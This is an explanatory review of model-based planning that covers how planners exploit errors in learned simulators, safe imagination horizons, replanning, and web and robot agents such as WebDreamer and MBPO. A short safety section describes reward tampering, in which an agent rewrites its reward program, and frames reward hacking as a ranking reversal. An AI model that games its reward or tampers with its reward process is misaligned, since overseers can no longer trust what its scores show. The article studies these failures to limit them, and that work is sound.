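# Short horizons, replanning and real execution as limits on a planner's use of simulator errors

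## How planners act on imagined outcomes and exploit simulator errors

In model-based planning, an AI agent predicts where several possible actions would lead and takes the one with the best predicted outcome. The predictions come from a simulator, which much of the literature calls a world model. This is a learned model that takes in the current situation and an action and returns what would follow. Roboticists used to get such predictions mostly from physics engines, programs that apply simplified physical laws. Many simulators today are neural networks that learned from data how web pages, rooms or robot arms respond to an agent's actions. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any learned model of how an environment changes that helps an agent predict and decide. It traces the idea to a control system described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber,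 in which one module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions.

An agent that shops online can submit an order or change a privacy setting, and the browser's back button reverses neither. A robot that tries a bad movement may break something. With a simulator, the agent can look at the likely consequences before it acts. But every learned simulator has errors, and a planner is especially likely to run into the ones that make an outcome look better than it is, because it searches for the outcome that seems best.

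### Propose, simulate, score, act

The planner uses the simulator to choose actions. It proposes some candidates, simulates what each would lead to, scores these imagined outcomes, and acts on the candidate with the best score. The agent then looks at the world again and, in most designs, repeats the process.

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, an agent that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to carry out tasks on websites. The agent starts with an instruction and a screenshot of the current page. GPT-4o suggests several next actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box, and a second prompt has it filter out the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, GPT-4o writes a short description of how the page would change. Another prompt has it score that description against the instruction: 1 if the task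 would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track, and 0 if the agent would have gone wrong. The system averages the scores over several simulations of the same action, and the browser carries out the action with the highest average. These scores are based on GPT-4o's descriptions, not on how the real website responds to the action.

### What goes into the simulator and what comes out

A language model is one kind of simulator. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns a written description of the next state. That state may be a web page, the output of a terminal command, a reply from another program or a human user's next message. The input need not be text (WebDreamer's is a screenshot). Some of these simulators write out the whole next state, while others, including WebDreamer,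 describe only what the action changes. The shorter form suits web pages, where a click may alter a handful of elements in a page thousands of words long. People can read these text predictions and spot an odd one. But free-form text only weakly constrains consistency, so a fluent description can include a link that the page does not have.

A video generator takes the current camera view and a candidate plan and produces the frames the agent would see if it followed that plan. Generators accept different forms of instruction, so *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which runs many of them through the same planning loop, translates each plan into a text prompt, a camera path or a list of low-level commands. In a camera path, for example, one forward step becomes a movement of 0.2 metres and one turn becomes 22.5 degrees. A separate scorer, either a model that can interpret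 images or a simple rule, then rates the imagined footage. Video captures physical detail that words leave out, but its typical errors include objects that appear, vanish or deform in ways that violate physics, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026). Planning with video also takes a lot of computation, because the generator has to synthesise every candidate's future in visual detail (*LaLa-World*, 2026).

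A latent simulator predicts how an action will change a list of numbers, called features, that an encoder network computes from the camera image. It doesn't generate an image of the result. The planner scores a plan by the distance between the predicted final features and the features of a goal image. Researchers call this distance a cost because lower is better. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, study planners of this sort. The most common one, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, simulates them, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and then samples 300 new sequences that resemble those 30. After 30 rounds, it has simulated 9,000 sequences to produce a single plan. The drawback of latent simulators is that people can't spot errors in the predicted features without another tool to decode them.

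### How far to imagine and how much to execute

A planner can use any of these simulators to predict more than one step ahead. It feeds the first predicted state back in with a second action, feeds the result back in with a third, and so on. This chain of predictions is called an imagined rollout, and the number of steps in it before the planner scores the outcome is the imagination horizon, H. With H = 1, WebDreamer predicts only the page after the next click. With H = 2, it also simulates a follow-up action on that predicted page and predicts the resulting page.

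H counts simulator steps, and the number of actions per step varies between simulators. The latent models that Tian and colleagues examine predict one state for every block of five actions, so a plan with H = 5 spans 25 actions.

A second number, the execution length K, is how many of the planned actions the agent carries out in reality before it observes and plans again. If K equals H and the agent revises nothing on the way, it is acting open-loop, executing the whole plan without using new observations to correct it. If K is smaller than H, the agent executes the first K actions, observes, and plans again from the state it has actually reached. This is replanning, which control engineers call model-predictive control (MPC). For example, a robot crossing a room might imagine ten steps each time (H = 10) and take one before replanning (K = 1), or take all ten without observing along the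 way (K = 10). The imagined rollouts can be identical in the two cases, but the agent relies on them for longer in the second.

### Random errors, compounding errors and errors that the search finds

"The simulator is wrong" can mean at least three things, and they call for different remedies.

Some simulator errors are random. For example, a simulator may predict a delivery cost of £3 when the true cost is £4, and on another occasion predict £5. These errors scatter around the true value and are unrelated to what the agent wants. When an action is fixed in advance, they largely average out over many predictions.

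Errors compound only in a rollout, where each prediction builds on the previous one. Later steps inherit earlier mistakes and can add to them. For example, a simulator might predict that clicking "Checkout" opens a payment form when the site actually requires a login first. Its next prediction, about filling in the form, may be sensible but still useless, because the agent won't be on that page. Zidan and colleagues list compounding error among the field's persistent problems.

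The remaining trouble lies in the way the planner uses the predictions. Write the predicted score of an action *a* as its true value plus an error:

Ŝ(a) = S(a) + e(a)

Take a good action *g* and a worse one *b*. The planner wrongly prefers *b* exactly when

e(b) − e(g) > S(g) − S(b),

that is, when the simulator's error favours *b* by more than the real gap between the two. An error that makes a bad action look even worse does no harm. An error that flatters it can decide the matter. With many candidates, moreover, there are many bad actions on which a flattering error could fall. If each bad candidate has an independent 2 per cent chance of an error large enough to put it on top, the chance that at least one of them gets there is about 6 per cent with three candidates and about 87 per cent with a hundred. So even random errors stop washing out once a planner chooses among the results, because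 it chooses after seeing the scores and takes the highest.

Tian and colleagues make the same point in terms of cost. Some candidates have a low predicted cost because they really would reach the goal, others only because the model's estimate is too low, and a longer search can keep more of these underestimated ones. They compare this process to adversarial examples in image recognition. If a program adjusts an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, the result may be a mosaic of coloured blocks that no person would take for a cat. In planning, the actions correspond to the image and the predicted cost corresponds to the classifier's confidence.

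Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, call this model exploitation. The agent chooses an action, or a whole policy (a rule for choosing actions), because the simulator wrongly scores it above one that is better in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines exploitation by the same reversal, in which one of two policies scores higher in the simulator and the other scores higher in the real environment. Exploitation requires no intent, since a simple loop that picks the action with the highest score can do it.

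### An invented case: the shopping agent

In a made-up example, a shopping agent must buy a particular blue kettle for delivery today. The agent is on the kettle's product page, uses a language model as its simulator, and looks one step ahead. The planner has three candidate actions, and each receives a score between 0 and 1 for progress toward the goal.

| Candidate action | What the simulator predicts | Score | What the real site would show |
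|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Add to basket" | The basket opens with the kettle in it, and delivery options follow at checkout | 0.6 | The same, with same-day delivery on offer at checkout |
| Click "Delivery information" | A page of delivery times and prices | 0.4 | The same, with slightly different prices |
| Click "Today's offers" | A page that features the kettle, with a button marked "Buy now, delivered today" | 0.9 | A page of garden furniture, with no kettle and no such button |

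The agent clicks "Today's offers". Without the made-up button, that action would have ranked last, with a score of perhaps 0.1. The simulator also got the delivery prices wrong, but that error made no difference. The mistake came from a single false detail that the scorer happened to reward, not from compounding error, since H is 1 and no prediction was built on another. An agent that picked one of the three links at random would have chosen the bad one a third of the time, but the planner was certain to choose it because it compared all three and took the highest score.

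The made-up button resembles an error seen in WebDreamer. When Gu and colleagues had WebDreamer imagine several steps, the language model tended to propose follow-up actions that seemed helpful for the task even when the predicted page did not offer them. The scoring prompt includes a warning that predicted changes may not be faithful to the real site and that implausible ones probably mean failure. This warning can help only when the invention looks implausible. Many shops have a one-click purchase button, so a scorer has little reason to doubt this one.

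The effect of the mistake depends on what the agent does next. If it looks at the page that actually loads before acting again, it has wasted one click. If it follows a longer plan without looking, it next tries to click a button that does not exist on the garden furniture page that loaded.

### Why this matters for AI safety

Some proposed defences against misbehaving agents rely on the same loop. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that could gain more reward by interfering with the process that issues it than by doing their task. An agent might, for instance, rewrite the program that computes its reward. One remedy they analyse is for the agent to score simulated futures with its current reward function, not with the reward signal it would receive later. Rewriting the program then gains nothing, because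 the current function still gives a low score to futures in which the task is undone. Another remedy, aimed at agents that fool their own sensors, computes the reward from the agent's internal beliefs about the world. Both remedies assume that the agent has a predictive model. If a search can find errors in that model, the agent may leave its reward function alone and still pursue an outcome that exists only in the simulation. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) apply a related idea in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their learning agent forecasts how it would behave with and without a suspicious new experience, simulates both versions, and discards the experience if learning from it lowers the score by the agent's current standards. The simulator need not be exact, but behaviour that games the reward must still score lower in it than behaviour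 that does not. They used the environment's true dynamics for scoring in all but one small grid-based game, and they leave accurate learned simulators for larger environments to future work.

### Five design choices

Five design choices limit how far a planner can exploit its simulator's errors, and each trades some planning power for robustness. The planner can imagine only a step or two ahead, which gives errors less room to compound but hides later payoffs. It can replan after each real action, so that a false prediction steers the agent only briefly, but this requires a new search every time. It can sample several imagined futures for each action and average their scores. Averaging dilutes one-off errors, though not a mistake that recurs in every sample, and it uses simulations that could have gone to other candidates. The agent can also compare each prediction with what it then observes,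 as when a robot closes its gripper on an object that the simulator wrongly predicted it would lift. This check takes time and computation that could have gone to continuing the plan. Finally, the agent can try candidate actions for real and judge the actual results. This removes the simulator from the decision, but it is slow and works only where the agent can undo its actions or tolerate the consequences.

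## How far ahead a flawed simulator can be trusted

Looking further ahead lets a planner take account of later rewards but exposes it to more simulator error. Reinforcement learning researchers have worked out this tradeoff, and for simple environments they can calculate how far ahead a planner can look before a simulator of a given accuracy could badly mislead it. The limit is often short, from about four steps to a few dozen, and it depends on an error measure that is hard to obtain for the simulators agents now use.

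### Discounting and the effective horizon

Most of this theory describes how far ahead an agent looks by a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for only γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives in one step, about 0.35 if it arrives in ten, and almost nothing if it arrives in fifty. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of

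1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ).

This sum is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Researchers call it the effective horizon, written h below, because the agent weighs the future about as heavily as one that counts that many steps in full and ignores the rest. The imagination horizon H ends a rollout at a fixed step, whereas discounting gradually reduces the weight of later steps.

### The simulation lemma

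The value of a policy is the discounted total reward an agent can expect from following it. This value is usually slightly different in the simulator than in the real environment. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, puts an upper bound on this difference.

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the simulator gets the rewards right but the consequences of actions slightly wrong. Let δ (delta) be its worst error for any single action in any state. More exactly, δ is the largest difference between the probability that the simulator gives to some outcome, or set of outcomes, and the true probability. With δ = 0.01, the simulator never puts more than 1 per cent of the probability in the wrong place. Then, for every policy π,

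|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²,

where V is the policy's real value and V̂ its value in the simulator. The bound therefore grows with the square of the effective horizon. One factor of h is there because the simulator can send the imagined agent to a wrong state at any of the roughly h steps that count. The other is there because each such mistake can spoil all the reward that comes after it, which is worth up to h.

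With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the simulated value can be off by up to 0.9 when the maximum return is 10. With the same simulator and γ = 0.99, it can be off by up to 99 when the maximum return is 100, so the bound is almost uninformative.

Part of this is an artefact of the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, so over a long horizon it counts more than all the probability there is. They track instead how much of the imagined distribution of states still overlaps with the real one. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)^t. With correct rewards, their bound on the gap is

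h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

For δ = 0.01, the bound on the gap is about 0.83 at h = 10 and about 50 at h = 100. Lobel and Parr show that no smaller bound is possible under the same assumptions. In their example, the agent stays in one state and receives a reward of 1 at every step, but the simulator wrongly gives it a probability δ, at each step, of moving to a state where it receives no reward from then on. The resulting gap equals the bound.

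The lemma covers one fixed policy, whereas a planner picks the policy that scores best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's real value falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the lemma's bound. The chosen policy scores at least as well in the simulator as the truly best policy. It can therefore be worse in reality only by as much as the simulator overrates it plus as much as the simulator underrates the best policy, and the lemma bounds each of these errors.

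### When the simulator reverses a ranking

A wrong value misleads a planner only when it puts a worse policy above a better one. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Logan Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this a value inversion and prove that almost any error makes one possible.

Under the theorem, every imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it is "trivial", meaning that it gives every policy the same value, or "equivalent", meaning that it ranks all the policies in the true order despite getting some probabilities wrong. The theorem requires the set of policies to include at least one policy together with every policy that can be made from it by slightly changing the probabilities with which it takes each action in each state.

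The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the real value and the simulated value each have a direction in which they rise fastest. If these directions differ at any point, some small step from there raises the simulated value and lowers the real one, and the policies before and after that step form an exploitable pair. Avoiding such pairs would require the two directions to match at every point, but then the two values would rise and fall together everywhere and the simulator would be equivalent.

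The reversed pairs are not limited to bad policies, because the same proof applies if the planner considers only policies within a narrow margin of the best one, or only policies that are almost deterministic. However, the proof doesn't establish how large the reversal is. It needs only a tiny step, so the two policies may differ by an amount too small to matter.

The theorem also covers reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function and badly on the intended one. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as the same kind of reversal, with two reward functions in place of an environment and its simulator. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show how to turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking. Suppose policy π is better in the real environment, but policy π′ scores higher in the simulator. They construct a new reward function that rewards the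 actions π′ takes more often than π in the real environment and penalizes those it takes less often. The new function ranks π′ above π, while the true one ranks π above π′.

The conversion does not work in the other direction, as a task from the same paper illustrates. In each of its two states, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. The agent can choose among three policies: always take the rewarded action, never take it, or take the same action in both states, which is rewarded in only one of them. Wherever the actions lead, the first policy earns the most, the second earns nothing, and the third earns something in between. A wrong reward function could easily reverse this order, but an error about the consequences of actions cannot, because it changes a policy's value only by changing where the agent ends up.

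### The safe horizon

Because small reversals are almost unavoidable, Bhamidipaty and colleagues ask when large ones are impossible. They call a simulator ε-exploitable if one policy scores more than ε higher than another in reality but more than ε lower in the simulator. The designer sets ε to the largest confident mistake they are willing to risk.

The simulation lemma does most of the work. For the simulator to prefer π′ by more than ε when π is really better by more than ε, its errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. At least one of the errors must then exceed ε. This cannot happen if the horizon is short enough to keep Lobel and Parr's bound at or below ε. Setting their bound equal to ε and solving for h gives the longest horizon with this guarantee:

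h_safe = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With rewards between 0 and 1, a natural choice is ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step. The formula then simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Simulator error δ | Safe effective horizon for ε = 1 | Discount factor at that horizon | Quick rule √(ε/δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4.2 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 0.001 | about 33 | 0.97 | 32 |

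The quick rule drops the smaller terms and is slightly stricter than the full formula. Under this rule, planning twice as far requires a simulator with about a quarter of the error. As δ approaches 1, meaning the simulator can be completely wrong about some action, the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, or two effective steps in this example.

The strictness of the guarantee depends on what ε is compared with. An agent with h = 11 can earn at most 11 in total, so a reversal of 1 is about 9 per cent of the maximum, while at h = 33 it is only 3 per cent. A designer could instead tolerate reversals up to a fixed share s of the attainable total. The square-root rule, which assumes a fixed tolerated loss, then no longer applies, and the same equation gives a horizon of 1 + s/((1 − s)δ). For s = 10 per cent and δ = 0.001, that is about 112 effective steps instead of 33.

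### Ignored rewards against estimation error

The safe horizon protects against reversals at whatever horizon the planner uses, but it doesn't account for what the agent loses by neglecting later rewards. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) adds that loss to the loss from reversals.

They separate the horizon of the task from the horizon of the planner. Let h_task be the effective horizon on which the task will judge the agent, and h the one the planner uses, which may be shorter. The planner builds its simulator by observing each action in each state n times and counting the outcomes. It then finds the policy that is best in this simulator at horizon h, and the agent carries it out in reality. The planning loss is how much worse this policy does than the best possible one, judged at h_task, from the starting state where the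 difference is largest. With rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that, except with a small probability p,

planning loss ≤ (h_task − h) + 2h² · √( log(2·S·A·N / p) / (2n) ).

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and N is the number of policies that are best at horizon h under at least one possible set of consequences.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it vanishes when the planner looks as far ahead as the task requires. The second is the loss from planning with an estimated simulator, which grows with the square of h and shrinks with more data. Because a longer horizon reduces the first term but increases the second, an intermediate horizon is generally best, and more data makes the best horizon longer.

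Jiang and colleagues tested how a planner's discount factor, γ, affects its performance in 1,000 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each. They built simulators from between 5 and 50 short recordings of random behaviour and judged the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. As the planner's γ increased, the loss first fell and then rose. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but even with 50 recordings it was on average far below 0.99. They found the same pattern in a planner that searches a tree of possible futures, where programmers usually set the search depth to about 1/(1 − γ). This planner had an accurate simulator but could draw only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures from it. An intermediate depth earned the most reward each time, and the best depth increased with the number of draws, just as the best γ had increased with the amount of data.

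Neural network simulators can show this pattern too. *HaM-World* (2026) reports tests of a learned simulator on four control tasks, using planners that differed only in their horizon, H. The best H was between 6 and 14 on every task. At H = 20, planning took three to five times as much computation as at the default H of 6, but results were 9 to 86 per cent worse on three of the four tasks.

The horizon that avoids large reversals can be quite different from the one that best limits the total loss. If δ is known, one can replace the second term of Jiang and colleagues' bound with twice Lobel and Parr's. For a task with h_task = 100 and a simulator with δ = 0.01, the safe horizon for ε = 1 is 11, where the loss is guaranteed to be at most 91 out of a possible 100. This limit falls to about 82 at a horizon of 40 and rises to 99.5 at the full 100. The best guarantee on performance therefore comes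 from planning almost four times as far as the safe horizon, but this allows larger reversals. All of these guarantees are weak because they have to hold for the worst environment that fits the assumptions.

### Why a shorter horizon prevents planner overfitting

A short horizon limits compounding error, and it also reduces the count N in Jiang and colleagues' bound, which is the number of policies that could be best. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best whatever the actions lead to (unless two actions tie). As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the actions' consequences, and close to γ = 1 almost any policy could be. As with a longer list of candidate actions, more policies mean more chances that one looks good only because of an accident in the data. This is overfitting, as when a very flexible curve drawn through a few points follows their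 random scatter as well as the underlying trend.

Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, generalise the point. If a planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies, its loss is at most the gap between the best policy overall and the best one in the set, plus twice the simulator's largest error on any policy in the set. A smaller set makes the gap larger and the worst error smaller. Lowering γ is one way to shrink the set. Arumugam and colleagues also had the planner assume that the agent would act at random a fixed share of the time, because a policy that won't be followed exactly is harder to tailor to a quirk of the simulator. The results nearly mirrored those for γ, with a moderate amount of randomness working best and less of it needed as the simulator improved.

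Jiang and colleagues had left open how the number of policies that could be optimal grows with the discount factor γ. If it jumped suddenly from one to nearly all policies at some value of γ, lowering γ would be of little use as a control. Arumugam and colleagues estimated the number for random environments with ten states and found that it grew gradually, from 1 at γ = 0 to roughly 20 near γ = 0.99.

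With these counts, however, the bound is far too pessimistic to use for setting a horizon. With fewer than about 50,000 observations of every action in every state, it is lowest at γ = 0, which means ignoring the future entirely. Above about 900,000, it is lowest at the full γ. In the experiments, an intermediate γ already gave the best results with 5 to 50 recordings of ten steps each. The bound correctly predicts that more data favors a longer horizon, but it greatly overestimates how much data is needed.

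Later work has refined the explanation. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) proved that, for several standard algorithms that learn values directly from experience, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping it and adding a penalty term to the training objective. The benefit depended on the amount of data, which situations the data covered, and how quickly the agent's experience moved between them. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) gave an agent a series of related tasks and let it use what it had learned from earlier ones to build its simulator of the next. As the series grew longer, the agent could plan further ahead without collecting more data on each task.

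How far ahead an agent should plan depends on the structure of its environment as well as the amount of data. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call the earlier bounds loose because they ignore this structure. Their own bound depends on how strongly actions influence the next state and how much the agent's state affects later reward. If either influence is weak, planning over a short horizon loses little reward. One example is a recommendation system whose best suggestion tomorrow doesn't depend on what it suggests today. Lefebvre and Durand also argue that a short horizon may be especially suitable for agents that see only part of their environment, as robots and web agents usually do.

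### Limits of the theory

All these bounds describe the worst case, and most simulators do better. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the guarantee with the actual reversals in a few small examples at γ = 0.9, where an agent can earn at most 10. In one pair with δ = 0.81, the guarantee allowed reversals of up to 8.8, but the largest was 0.66. Another pair had a smaller error, δ = 0.64, but its largest reversal was 4.35 because of where the simulator's errors fell.

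In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) added noise to a perfect simulator of a small grid world, in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move about. They added the noise either to the details that matter for the task or to the irrelevant ones. Two simulators whose total prediction error differed by less than 1 per cent led to success rates of 97 and 37 per cent. Noise in the relevant details did little until it was large enough to put the imagined agent in the wrong square, and then the success rate collapsed. Looking further ahead made the relevant errors worse.

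The environment itself can also dampen or amplify errors. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves that a latent simulator's rollout error stays bounded if its learned dynamics shrink small differences between states. If they preserve differences, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and if they magnify differences, the upper bound on the error grows exponentially. For example, a small error in a ball's predicted starting position matters little if the ball rolls into a bowl, but can matter a lot if the ball starts on a ridge.

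A second weakness of the safe horizon is that its direct guarantee covers only how policies are ranked. A simulator in which actions have no effect gives every policy the same value, so it can never confidently prefer the wrong one, but it is also useless for planning. One of the small examples is of this kind, and it produced no reversals despite δ = 0.4. For horizons within the safe limit, Lobel and Parr's argument also bounds performance, since the planner's choice can be worse than the best policy by at most 2ε. This bound holds only when both are judged at the planner's own short horizon, so it doesn't account for harm that arrives later. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly notes that a short rollout can be accurate and still leave open whether a plan meets a safety condition over the long run.

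The safe-horizon theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and actions and that the agent can see which state it is in. Neither assumption holds for a robot with a camera. The theorem's effective horizon h also does not correspond exactly to a web agent's H. At h = 1 the agent counts only the reward of its immediate action and never uses the simulator, whereas an agent with H = 1, like the kettle-shopping agent described earlier, scores the page that the simulator predicts. That score also has to stand in for the value of everything that happens afterwards. The theorem does not include such a terminal value, although other bounds do.

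The largest practical obstacle is δ, the error on the worst combination of state and action, because nobody can check every web page or camera view. In the kettle example, if the simulator gives the made-up button a probability of 1, then δ is 1, even if the simulator predicts every other page perfectly. Under the formula, the effective horizon could then be at most 1 + ε. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, suspect that false predictions in video and other generative simulators concentrate in situations that the training data barely cover. If they are right, the error that sets δ occurs where developers have the least data to measure it.

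Developers can measure only a simulator's average error, which depends heavily on how they take the average. In *CTE-Bench*, Zhang (2026) asked four language models to predict how small software services would respond to a series of calls after someone had changed their code or stored data. The services are deterministic, so the error on a call is the chance that the model gets the response wrong. A trivial predictor that ignored the change was right on 76 per cent of all calls, but on none of the calls whose response the change affected. On those calls, the models were right 54 to 62 per cent of the time when they could see the correct responses to earlier calls, but only 25 to 33 per cent of the time when they had to build on their own earlier predictions, as in a rollout. These models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the strongest available. But even if we treat their best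 average, 62 per cent, as the worst case, the error would be about 0.38 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 would be about 2.6 steps.

Measured error also changes with the agent's behaviour. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), the researchers trained an agent in a text-based environment with a language model as its simulator. The simulator exactly predicted 84 to 86 per cent of the results of the agent's actions throughout training if they kept updating it. With a fixed simulator, accuracy fell from 81 to 68 per cent because the agent learned to act differently and reached different situations, a decline that a test before training would have missed.

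A low one-step error does not guarantee that a simulator is good for longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), a reproduction of earlier work on a latent simulator, compares three versions whose one-step errors differ by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better over short distances, but over long distances the two most accurate did worse than an agent that moved at random. The test covers one task with 50 attempts per condition, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it is enough to show that developers can't infer a safe planning depth from a one-step accuracy score.

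A designer who can't measure δ can still choose a horizon by experiment. Jiang and colleagues built a simulator from most of their data and planned in it with several values of γ. They then scored each resulting policy in a second simulator, built from the data they had held back. Choosing γ this way did nearly as well as the best fixed value at every amount of data they tried. However, a simulator built from a small held-out sample can make short-sighted policies look better than they are. The method also never runs the policies in the real environment, so it misses any error that appears in both parts of the data.

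## Imagining only one or a few steps ahead

Designers who choose the horizon by experiment have often settled on very short rollouts, sometimes a single step, both for agents that learn to control simulated robots and for agents that use websites.

### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). An MBPO agent learns a policy from practice data generated by the simulator. The policy then chooses the real actions by itself, whereas the kettle-shopping agent compares imagined outcomes at the moment of acting. Simulator errors can still do harm, because training favours whichever policy scores best on the imagined data.

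Many earlier methods started each rollout at the beginning of the task. The standard robot-control tasks last 1,000 steps, so a prediction for step 900 would build on 899 earlier predictions, and researchers often tested such methods on shortened tasks. In MBPO, the length of a rollout doesn't depend on the length of the task. The agent acts in the real environment, which in these experiments is a physics engine called MuJoCo, and stores every state it reaches. The algorithm then picks stored states at random and runs the current policy in the simulator for H steps from each one. Janner and colleagues call this a branched rollout. With H = 1, a branch from step 900 of a real attempt predicts step 901 without relying on any other prediction, and many such branches can cover the whole task. Richard Sutton's Dyna algorithm had already used such one-step branches in 1990.

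### A bound that favours no simulator at all

Starting from stored states has a cost of its own. The states come from earlier versions of the policy, and the current version might rarely visit them. Janner and colleagues prove a bound that weighs this cost against simulator error. Let ε_π be the largest difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of the old policy and those of the current one. Let ε_m be the simulator's average one-step error on the states that the old policy visited. With h for the effective horizon, as before, and r_max for the largest possible reward, the bound simplifies to

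real return ≥ return in branched rollouts − 2 · r_max · h · [(γ^H · h + 2) · ε_π + H · (ε_m + 2ε_π)].

Everything after the minus sign is the possible loss. The part with γ^H comes from the outdated starting states, and it shrinks as rollouts get longer because the current policy has more time to reach the states it would normally visit. The part multiplied by H comes from simulator error. Adding one step to the rollout lowers the first part by γ^H · ε_π and raises the second by ε_m + 2ε_π. Since γ^H is at most 1, the increase is at least twice the reduction. Taken literally, the bound is therefore best at H = 0, even if the simulator makes no errors on the old data, and H = 0 means not using the simulator at all.

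The 2ε_π in the second part is responsible. It encodes a pessimistic assumption about how quickly the simulator gets worse as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Janner and colleagues measured the actual rate. They trained a simulator on one policy's data, went on improving the policy without retraining the simulator, and recorded the prediction error for each new version of the policy. The error grew as the policy changed, but it grew more slowly the more data the simulator had learned from. They could then replace the assumed error with an estimate of the error on the current policy's states, ε_m′, which gives

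real return ≥ return in branched rollouts − 2 · r_max · h · [γ^H · h · ε_π + H · ε_m′].

Under this version, another step helps as long as γ^H · ε_π is larger than ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best H is about 160 if the simulator's error is 0.02, 23 if it is 0.08, and 0 if it is 0.1 or more. The result justifies some use of the simulator, but the best H is so sensitive to the error that the result is little help in choosing a length. Janner and colleagues chose the lengths by experiment.

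### The Hopper experiments

MBPO needed far less real experience than methods without a simulator. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm it builds on, did after 3 million.

Janner and colleagues varied the rollout length H on Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot learns to hop forward. The best results came from raising H from 1 to 15 during training, though keeping H at 1 retained much of the benefit. The simulator was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but the policy learned less well from them than from shorter ones. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

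A single imagined step can help this much because a stored record shows only what followed the action the agent took at the time. The simulator can also predict what would follow the action the current policy would take in the same state. Because it can make many such predictions, Janner and colleagues could update the policy 20 to 40 times per real step, more than is usually stable without simulated data. When they gave soft actor-critic a similar number of updates but no simulator, it learned only slightly faster than usual.

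They also checked for model exploitation by comparing a trained Hopper policy's returns in the simulator and in the real environment. The two matched closely, and on other tasks the simulator tended to underestimate the real return. A policy that had exploited the simulator would have high returns there and low returns in the real environment.

One-step rollouts have helped less on other tasks. *Adaptive Rollout Length for Model-Based RL Using Model-Free Deep RL* (Bhatia, Thomas and Zilberstein, 2022) cites a 2018 study in which Holland and colleagues found that one-step rollouts gained little over learning without a simulator when the states had many dimensions. They concluded that rollouts must be longer to produce experience the agent doesn't already have.

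### WebDreamer: predicting one click

WebDreamer, the web agent described earlier, uses its simulator when choosing each action, with H = 1 and K = 1. In one example from Gu and colleagues, set on a shopping site, GPT-4o first proposes a fixed number of likely actions, such as clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into a text box. Because some pages offer many sensible actions and others only one, a self-refinement stage then discards proposals that don't fit the task. The agent simulates and scores the remaining actions. "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8, so the browser clicks it. The agent then observes the page that actually loads and repeats the process. It stops when GPT-4o judges the task finished, when it reaches the step limit, or when it keeps repeating an action.

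Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with two other agents that use GPT-4o. The reactive agent picks an action directly from the current page. The tree-search agent carries out several actions on the website and goes back when a path looks poor. It goes back by resetting the website and repeating the actions that led to the earlier page, which is possible only on a private copy of a site. The VisualWebArena benchmark allows this because its 233 tasks run on self-hosted shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites. The other two benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live, use real websites.

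| | Reactive agent | WebDreamer, H = 1 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on VisualWebArena | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Success on Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | 26% | 37% | not feasible |
| Success on Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) | 20.2% | 25.0% | not feasible |
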